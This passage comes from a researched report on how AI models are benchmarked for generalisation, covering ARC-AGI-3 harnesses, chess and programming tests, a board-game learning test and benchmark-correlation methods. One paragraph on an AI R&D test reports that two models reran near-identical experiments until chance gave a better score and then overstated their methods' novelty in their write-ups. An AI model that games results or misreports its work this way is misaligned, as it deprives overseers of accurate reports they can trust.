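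Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A player that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it takes. The final score is the average over all games. A model could score 25% by finishing every level with twice the baseline number of actions, or by playing a quarter of the games perfectly and scoring zero in the rest.

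For the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. ARC Prize ranked the players who completed each level by how many actions they took and used the median player's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of players completed it. The baseline therefore leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

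### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to the maximum in under eight months. The table combines the launch scores with later figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and its posts on individual models. Apart from the first row, it lists only models relevant to the comparison below. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test.

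| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.50% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Almost certainly standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% | Provider adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Probably provider adapter |

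The standard harness is the same for every company's model. It carries forward the notes a model writes in its visible replies, but not its private reasoning. The provider adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer offers to customers. ARC Prize introduced it with the GPT-6 results in September, so Claude Opus 5's July score almost certainly came from the standard harness. The combined results table lists a single figure for GPT-6.2 without identifying the harness.

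OpenAI had prompted the change. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

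According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that such settings were fair if available to all customers and not developed for the test. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. His reply means that some of the July gap between GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 may have come from the settings.

### The model's share and the harness's share

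GPT-6 Astra allows the cleanest comparison because ARC Prize tested it in two setups on the same private games. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, so the harness accounts for 37 points. OpenAI's best score in the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and that gain came from the model itself.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but that headline is too strong. The memory features contain nothing about the games, and the standard harness makes a model forget its reasoning after each move, a handicap that no human tester had. ARC Prize reasonably argues for keeping the standard harness because it treats all companies alike and a future AGI should be able to cope with it by taking good notes. But 99.9% is the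 better guide to what the model can do when its users run it normally.

The results at different reasoning settings also suggest that memory affects scores. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It did better there with no extended reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

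### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra turned each game into a small set of written rules. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make in which order. For example, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" listed changes to two mechanisms in one game. Claude Opus 5 did something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't write such rules in the paint game, where it had the facts but no rule connecting them.

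ARC Prize found that with OpenAI's memory features Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In Chollet's formula, this means it needed less experience of each game than people did. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because ARC Prize paid its human testers a $5 bonus for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to plan their moves carefully. Astra could reason at length between moves without lowering its score. That reasoning was expensive, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus.

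Even so, Astra needed very few trials within a single game, which answers the common criticism that AI needs vast numbers of them to learn. But the formula also counts the experience a system brings to the task, and people and models differ greatly in this, since a tester had ordinary life experience to draw on and Astra had everything in its training.

### Good at puzzles, poor at games

Several models that score high on ARC-AGI-2 do not do well on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 does not show a general ability to learn new tasks.

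| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score about two points apart on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Differences in harness may explain some of the gap on the games, since Sonnet may have had better memory features, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. The two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6's score on the public games, and three times Inkling's score would still be under 8%.

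Part of the explanation may be that developers prepared their models for the puzzle format, which has been public since 2019 and makes practice material easy to generate. The games also require skills that the puzzles didn't, such as choosing what to try next and keeping track of discoveries over hundreds of moves. A model could be good at finding a rule in given examples but bad at collecting its own evidence. On either explanation, learning new tasks involves more than one ability, and ARC-AGI-2 measured only part of it.

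### Did developers train on similar games?

The same doubt applies to the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games show the format, and a company could generate thousands of similar ones. A program can also check whether a player has won, so the games suit reinforcement learning well. ARC Prize calls this kind of training domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from its official scores, but it can't inspect companies' training data.

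ARC Prize has some protection against leakage. The private games differ from the public ones by design, and the companies whose models it tests must agree not to retain data. But ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible over time, because the models run on the companies' own computers. OpenAI's researchers also point out that GPT-5.6 had beaten other games, including Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Because that game is a sequel to a well-known one, beating it is weaker evidence of learning from scratch than beating an ARC-AGI-3 game would be.

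Astra's result would still be meaningful if the model had practised heavily on similar games, because each private game has its own rules that it would have to discover. Practice could teach it how to explore, for example by trying every key once and writing down the effects, and that skill does generalise to new games. But this would be local or modestly broad generalisation on Chollet's scale, not the developer-aware kind that ARC Prize set out to measure, and the scores are equally consistent with both.

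ARC Prize argued in its technical report that AI reasoning works only in fields where the model has enough knowledge and receives exact feedback. Astra's success is consistent with this claim if developers can generate and grade similar games automatically, even though the games avoid outside knowledge.

### What the community harnesses did

Outside developers reached 100% on the public games before GPT-6 existed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness called Tycho with 100.0% on 29 July, Retrodict with 99.9% on 19 July, and baseline1 with 99.0% on 15 July, for about $400. The developers reported these scores themselves.

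All three make a model behave more like a careful experimenter. In baseline1, the model writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. Retrodict requires any proposed rule to reproduce the whole recorded history before the model may make a move based on it. ARC Prize objects that scores on the public games are poor evidence of general ability, because the developers could study those games. To demonstrate this, it released its own harness, which gets 100% by replaying human moves.

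In an earlier experiment, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three games and then tested them on public games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness seems to have worked on one unseen game and failed on the other. ARC Prize nevertheless concludes that a harness made for particular games doesn't work on unseen ones.

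The rise on TR87 also shows that Opus 4.6 could perceive the game and reason about it well enough, and lacked only a good method. This helps explain the later jump in scores. ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. When ARC Prize later let Astra run code, the model wrote its own simulators and planners for each game, much as baseline1 instructs a model to do.

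### Does solving a puzzle mean knowing its rule?

A person who has understood the grey-cell puzzle can do more than complete one test grid. Beger and colleagues built PotARCin to check whether models can too. It asks a model to use a puzzle's rule in five other ways:

- write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid
- decide which of five input and output pairs follow the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
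- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

In the grey-cell puzzle, working backwards from the colours means putting the grey cells on the right for green rows, on the left for red rows and in the middle for yellow rows.

The experiment covered 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These three solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. Each of the five models passed all five extra tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tests on 1–8%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests on nearly twice as many (39% against 21%).

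Some of the drop is expected because a model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from real gaps in understanding, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. The difference is real but small, so much of what PotARCin detects is ordinary unreliability. When they varied the examples ten times for each of these puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

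The PotARCin paper also reports that models often contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. However, each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples and could not consult its program. A person would normally do all five tests in one sitting with the rule in mind. PotARCin therefore measures how reliably a model finds the same rule each time, more than whether it can reuse a rule it has found. A few examples also rarely determine a rule completely. The grey-cell examples, for instance, would also fit a rule for wider grids divided into three regions. A model that follows an alternative rule can be marked wrong without having misunderstood anything.

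The study has no human scores for the five tests, and most of the models ran at low reasoning settings. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which the study tested, scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3, so its results may not hold for models like GPT-6. The results do show that a model could score almost 90% on ARC-AGI-1 with a weak grasp of the rules. Astra's results on the games are some evidence of improvement, because a player must apply a rule from one level to new situations on the next.

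### Closed worlds

The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial can show what a key does. In a hospital or a market, the same action can turn out differently each time, and it may take hundreds of cases to learn whether it helps. In the games, nothing changes while the player thinks, there is an undo key, and the player is told when a level is complete. Every level has a solution, which people can usually find within 20 minutes. Astra's compact rules and exact plans work well under these conditions, but they would be harder to write for a world that changes by itself or has no agreed way to win.

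ARC Prize designed the games this way to isolate reasoning from other difficulties. Because the games were so simple, a model that couldn't learn to pour paint in the right direction was plainly not ready to learn an unfamiliar job, but success didn't show that a model was ready. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that saturation, when leading models score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to separate them, would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

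In its 2024 post on o3, ARC Prize proposed judging AGI's arrival differently, by whether anyone can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It has since created such tasks twice, for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. For its next tests, it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so ARC Prize may be running out of simple puzzles that the best models can't solve.

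## How do systems perform on other tasks they were not trained for?

ARC Prize keeps its tests unfamiliar by inventing every puzzle and game itself. Other researchers start from tasks that already exist, such as programming, chess or mathematics, which lets them test longer and more practical work. Outsiders can't measure how much such a task differs from a model's secret training data, so they rely on indirect signs that it is unfamiliar. The task may come from a game whose name the testers keep secret, use a programming language with little existing code, or be a problem that nobody had solved when the model's training ended.

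### A secret game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) from 100 positions in a puzzle-like variant of a well-known game. A program sampled random games, moved forward to the middle of each and kept the positions with a single best move. The model reads a position as text and submits one move, and an illegal move counts as wrong. Epoch AI withholds the game's name, the prompt, the positions and the models' transcripts so that developers can't prepare for the test.

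The closest human comparison comes from Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles, which work in much the same way. Epoch AI reports that five players rated from 1700 to 2400, roughly from good club player to master, solved between 40% and 75% of about 20 puzzles each. The mystery game may be easier or harder for people than chess.

Keeping a game variant secret protects against deliberate training on it, but models may still be familiar with the original game. If that game is well known, their training data probably includes a great deal about it. A good score would then show that this knowledge carries over to a variant, which is a fairly small step in generalisation. Outsiders can't judge how small, because they don't know what the variant changes.

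### Whole programs, in common and rare languages

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a model a program that it can run but not read. The model also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. It must write its own program that produces exactly the same output. A solution counts only if it passes every test, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that a model can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for other programming languages.

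One of the programs in MirrorCode is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, but nobody was timed doing it. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly they failed. When MirrorCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The current leaderboard drops the small programs and allows each attempt a week and 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the launch paper.

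The target programs are open source, and models have probably seen the original code in pretraining, so Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised, so recall is unlikely to be the main explanation for their successes. The leaderboard gives some further protection, because models usually write each program once in Go, a mainstream language, and once in Ada, for which much less public code exists. A model that had memorised gotree's original Go code could not copy it out in Ada, although it might still recall how the program was organised.

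*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses much rarer languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Python has between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many public repositories as these languages, and developers have no commercial reason to train models on them. The underlying operations are the same as in ordinary programming, so a model that understands programming should only need to learn a new notation. But people also find these languages awkward, so a low score could reflect that awkwardness as much as the model's unfamiliarity with them.

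MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that models can carry out very long projects on programs they don't remember. It is weaker evidence that they can do tasks far from their training, because programming is among the skills developers train for most. Reproducing whole programs may also become a familiar task, since by October 2026 *ProgramGym* (2026) had presented environments for training agents to do it.

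### Chess positions that nobody plays

Chess offers a way to estimate distance without seeing the training data, because databases record which positions people have reached. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

- familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
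- nearby positions, reached by ten random moves on each side and absent from the database
- remote positions, made by putting the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model had to name the best move in a chess position, and the chess engine Stockfish measured how much the chosen move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A perfect move loses 0 centipawns and a blunder loses well over 100. The maximum loss is 1,000, which is also the penalty for an illegal move.

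The study covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Only GPT-5 ran at two reasoning settings, and the table gives its results for moves written as a pair of squares, such as e2e4.

| Positions | Legal moves, minimal reasoning | Average loss, minimal reasoning | Legal moves, moderate reasoning | Average loss, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97% | 56 | 100% | 9 |
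| Nearby | 79% | 441 | 100% | 70 |
| Remote | 35% | 838 | 88% | 287 |

With little or no reasoning, the GPT models did no better on remote positions than a program choosing legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only the models' legal moves. Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, made illegal moves in 2% of familiar positions and 72% of remote ones. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 52% in remote ones.

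The fall to chance therefore describes models that answer almost immediately. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made a legal move in seven out of eight remote positions and cut its average loss by about two thirds. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because it widened the relative gap between familiar and remote positions. In the table, the remote loss rises from 15 to 31 times the familiar loss, but mostly because the familiar loss is now close to zero. Measured in centipawns, reasoning reduced the loss most on the remote positions.

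The remote positions also differ from the others in ways unrelated to training data. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal replies. These check positions account for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the remote set. Excluding them narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Claude also reached a limit on the length of its answer in 200 of the 500 remote positions, because it reasoned in the reply when the instructions asked only for a move and a short explanation. Excluding those cases lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72% to 54%.

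Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players on these positions. People would probably also choose worse moves on a random board, since expert players rely on recognising familiar patterns. But they would be less likely to break the rules, which are the same on every board, so the models' illegal moves are better evidence of a failure to generalise than their weaker ones. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so there are no results for GPT-6 Astra or other later models. The study also did not test any model at a high reasoning setting, which makes it a poor guide to what the best systems could do by December.

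Another chess study avoids the problem of secret training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own small model on about 525 million chess positions, each labelled with the move Stockfish rated best. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens, so they could be certain that the training data contained none.

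The chess system made legal moves in 97% of positions with too many pieces of one kind, and in 90% of an extreme set with up to 15 white knights. But it chose Stockfish's top move in only 30% of the positions with extra pieces, compared with 56% of ordinary ones, and in 2% of the extreme set. Some of that drop arises because an exact match is less likely when a position has several good moves. Still, the system's ability to make legal moves generalised much better than its ability to choose good ones.

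A transformer far smaller than GPT-5 can follow the rules in unusual positions after training on enough chess, so the large language models' failures are not inherent in transformers. Chess was only a tiny part of those models' training, and when they had no time to reason, they appeared to know the rules less well than the common positions.

### Getting better at a board game

All these tests measure how well a model does when it first meets a task. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also measures whether it improves with practice. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Almost everything in it is done with cards, so a model doesn't need to be good at interpreting images to play. The model plays the opening part of the game several times, and each playthrough would take an experienced person two to four hours. It can complete up to 21 objectives,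 which it has to discover for itself. It may take notes, and only the last playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

At the launch in July 2026, models played tolerably but did not improve. Epoch AI guessed that their first attempts were better than those of many beginners, but its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) shows that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The main reason was that the models handled fatigue poorly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets 15 rounds in a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, got fewer than eight rounds, and kept making the same mistake.

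The models also explored very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but each model used its favourite type of deck in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. So the models failed to work out good lessons themselves and made limited use of the ones they were given.

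To separate competence from learning, Epoch AI later compared each model's result after ten playthroughs with its result in a separate run of only two. The difference is the model's learning score. A model that reaches four objectives in the short run and nine in the long one scores five, while a model that reaches nine in both scores zero, even though they end up equally good. In July every model scored close to zero. Newer models beat older ones from the first playthrough, which suggests that the improvement came from training.

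This changed within months. By October, Epoch AI had measured a gain of five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting, and gains of two to three for other leading models. More recently, Ou identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure for Opus 5.5, unless the model improved only in that one setting.

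The human comparison is rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its staff's own networks, some of whom already knew the game, and 13 of them finished. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch AI measured learning as the difference between each person's first two playthroughs and their last two. People knew the early playthroughs didn't count, so they may have tried less hard at first, although Epoch AI did not see anyone treat those playthroughs as unimportant. If they did try less hard, the comparison exaggerates how much people learned, and the models are closer to them than it suggests.

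Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and the best human player had also relied on it. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure general skill at the game rather than the ability to find one trick. The ban makes sense for comparing models, but finding the trick also showed good learning or reasoning about an unfamiliar game.

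As with ARC-AGI-3, developers might have trained newer models on similar games. Practice on Earthborne Rangers itself would raise a model's score in both the short run and the long one, so it would not obviously increase the learning score. Practice at taking notes and revising a strategy over many different games would increase the learning score, but that skill is part of the general ability the test is meant to measure.

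The models can only keep what they learn in their notes or in the summaries that replace older parts of a long session. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. Poor note-taking may therefore largely explain the flat scores in July.

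The recent gains remove one of the clearest demonstrations that models couldn't learn from practice at all. They don't refute Patel's view that human-level continual learning is still years away, because ten playthroughs of one game with fixed rules offer much less varied experience than a job does. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which tracks how agents improve during very long tasks, also points to rapid progress, with the speed of learning doubling about every three months from one generation of models to the next.

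Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that models could barely beat this card game a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. These results show a large gain in competence between generations of models, but they don't show whether any one model gets better as it plays.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

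Unlike a secret game, an unsolved problem is guaranteed not to have its solution in anyone's training data. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which its staff discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, consists of such problems. The most famous result of this kind came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

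This rules out the view that models can only retrieve solutions and adapt them slightly. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a small variation on a published argument would not have been enough. In Chollet's terms, the known material contained too little of the solution for anyone to fill in the rest.

The kind of task was very familiar, though. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, and a model will have read much of what people have written about the hypothesis, including partial results and failed approaches. Alpöge also says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he guided the approach for part of the way. The proof shows that a system can go far beyond known results in a field it was heavily trained on, but no theorem can show whether the same system could master a field its training barely covered.

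### A training method the models had not seen

AI research is another field that models know well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had finished training too early for it to be in their training data. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

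Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method also made training much slower. After similar running times, it achieved only 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. In its own reasoning, Fable 5 described this as fishing. Both models then overstated in their write-ups how novel and useful their methods were.

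Epoch AI's follow-up experiments make it less clear that models fail because the answer lies outside their training data. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably read the SDPO paper in training, and Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. But Astra still fell short of the original result, and Fable 5.1 gave up on its version after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. If models can't fully match a method they know, their failure to invent it is partly a failure to carry out research well, and Sol's 15% doesn't only measure how far the task was from its training data.

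The human standard was also high, because SDPO is a published success. Many researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a better training method would have had nothing to publish. A fairer comparison would give other human researchers the same starting point and computing budget.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar pattern when it had agents improve a training procedure without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled ones in the literature. Much human research also combines known ideas, so this is a milder criticism than it sounds, but it contrasts with the results in mathematics. Timing may explain part of the contrast, since Sol and Fable 5 were several months old when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Differences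 in feedback probably explain another part. Lean rejects a false step every time a model submits it, whereas a useless training method will sometimes look good by luck.

A test based on an unseen paper also goes out of date quickly. After Epoch AI designed its experiment but before it published the results, companies released models with the answer in their training data. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise, and each time it will need a discovery newer than the models' training data.

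## Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

On the standard benchmarks, a model that leads in mathematics usually does well in programming and science too, and each new generation improves on almost everything at once. Abilities can still be uneven, as in a model that can prove theorems but struggles to run an experiment. Scores may rise together because models have one general ability, so improving it raises scores in every field, or because developers work on every field before each release.

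### One number for each model

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model, from 41 benchmarks. It cannot simply average the scores, because few models have taken the same tests. Developers stop reporting a test once their models master it, and there is little point in running a model from 2021 on research-level mathematics. Epoch AI instead uses the results of models that took both an old test and a new one to work out how much harder the new test is. This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common.

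Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

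Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score 6% and 80%. The same difference in capability therefore raises the score by 10 points on WinoGrande and 74 points on the harder benchmark.

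To find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, a program starts with guesses and adjusts them until its predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They gave the program no information about release dates or computing power. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

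Epoch AI scales the public version of the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows Epoch AI's published results for two mathematics tests. OTIS Mock AIME is at the level of school competitions, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% | 6% |
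| Claude Opus 4.1, no extended thinking | 138.6 | 40% | 6% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 138.6 | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 144.1 | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The index gives a fair idea of how a model will do, but it loses some information. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-mini have the same index but differ by 24 points on the school competition problems.

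### How closely do benchmarks agree?

One number can summarise 41 benchmarks this well only because they rank models in broadly similar orders. Epoch AI measured the agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as another programming test would.

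Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages, because both increase with age. Epoch AI says this applies to its own figures, since almost any benchmark will rank models released years apart in the same order.

This effect can be very large. Suppose nine models, three each from 2021, 2023 and 2025, are tested on two benchmarks that measure unrelated skills. Every newer model beats every older one on both. But within each year, the best of the three on one benchmark is the worst on the other, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all nine models, each year contributes rank differences of 2, 0 and 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 24) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.80, which is higher than Epoch AI's median.

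### A general component and a Claude component

Principal component analysis (PCA) analyses all the benchmarks together instead of in pairs. Suppose each model is a point on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is at right angles to it, across the cloud's width. With dozens of benchmarks the cloud has dozens of dimensions, but the procedure is the same. PCA finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most, then the one that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on.

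In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance in scores. Its largest weights were all positive and of similar size, between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model's position on this component is roughly its average score. Burnham filled gaps in the data with estimates from the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores look somewhat more orderly than they are.

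The second component was much weaker, and only just larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It had positive weights for tests of operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights for tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. This combination puzzled Burnham until a colleague recognised it as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise.

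Neither result accounts for the models' age, since Burnham's models were released over several years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by period and ran a PCA within each group, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. Scores on different benchmarks can therefore agree closely even among models of similar age, although this may be because the large models beat the small ones at everything. The first component's share fell to 80% for seven models from the next six months and to 64% for four later ones, by which time reasoning models had arrived.

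Krakauer interprets the decline as specialisation, with some models excelling at long searches for an answer and others at recalling knowledge. Four models are far too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges, and with so few models even unrelated scores tend to produce a large first component. The best models also had close to full marks on some of the four tests, so the differences between their scores on those tests are mostly noise.

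The ADeLe Team, who favour a different method, raise a more basic objection to PCA. PCA can only find abilities in which models differ. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability adds no variance, so no component will represent it. In July 2026, for example, hardly any model improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers. Learning from practice could not have appeared as a component then, however important it is for general intelligence. The team also points out that earlier analyses found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on which models and tests they included.

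### Deep and contingent explanations

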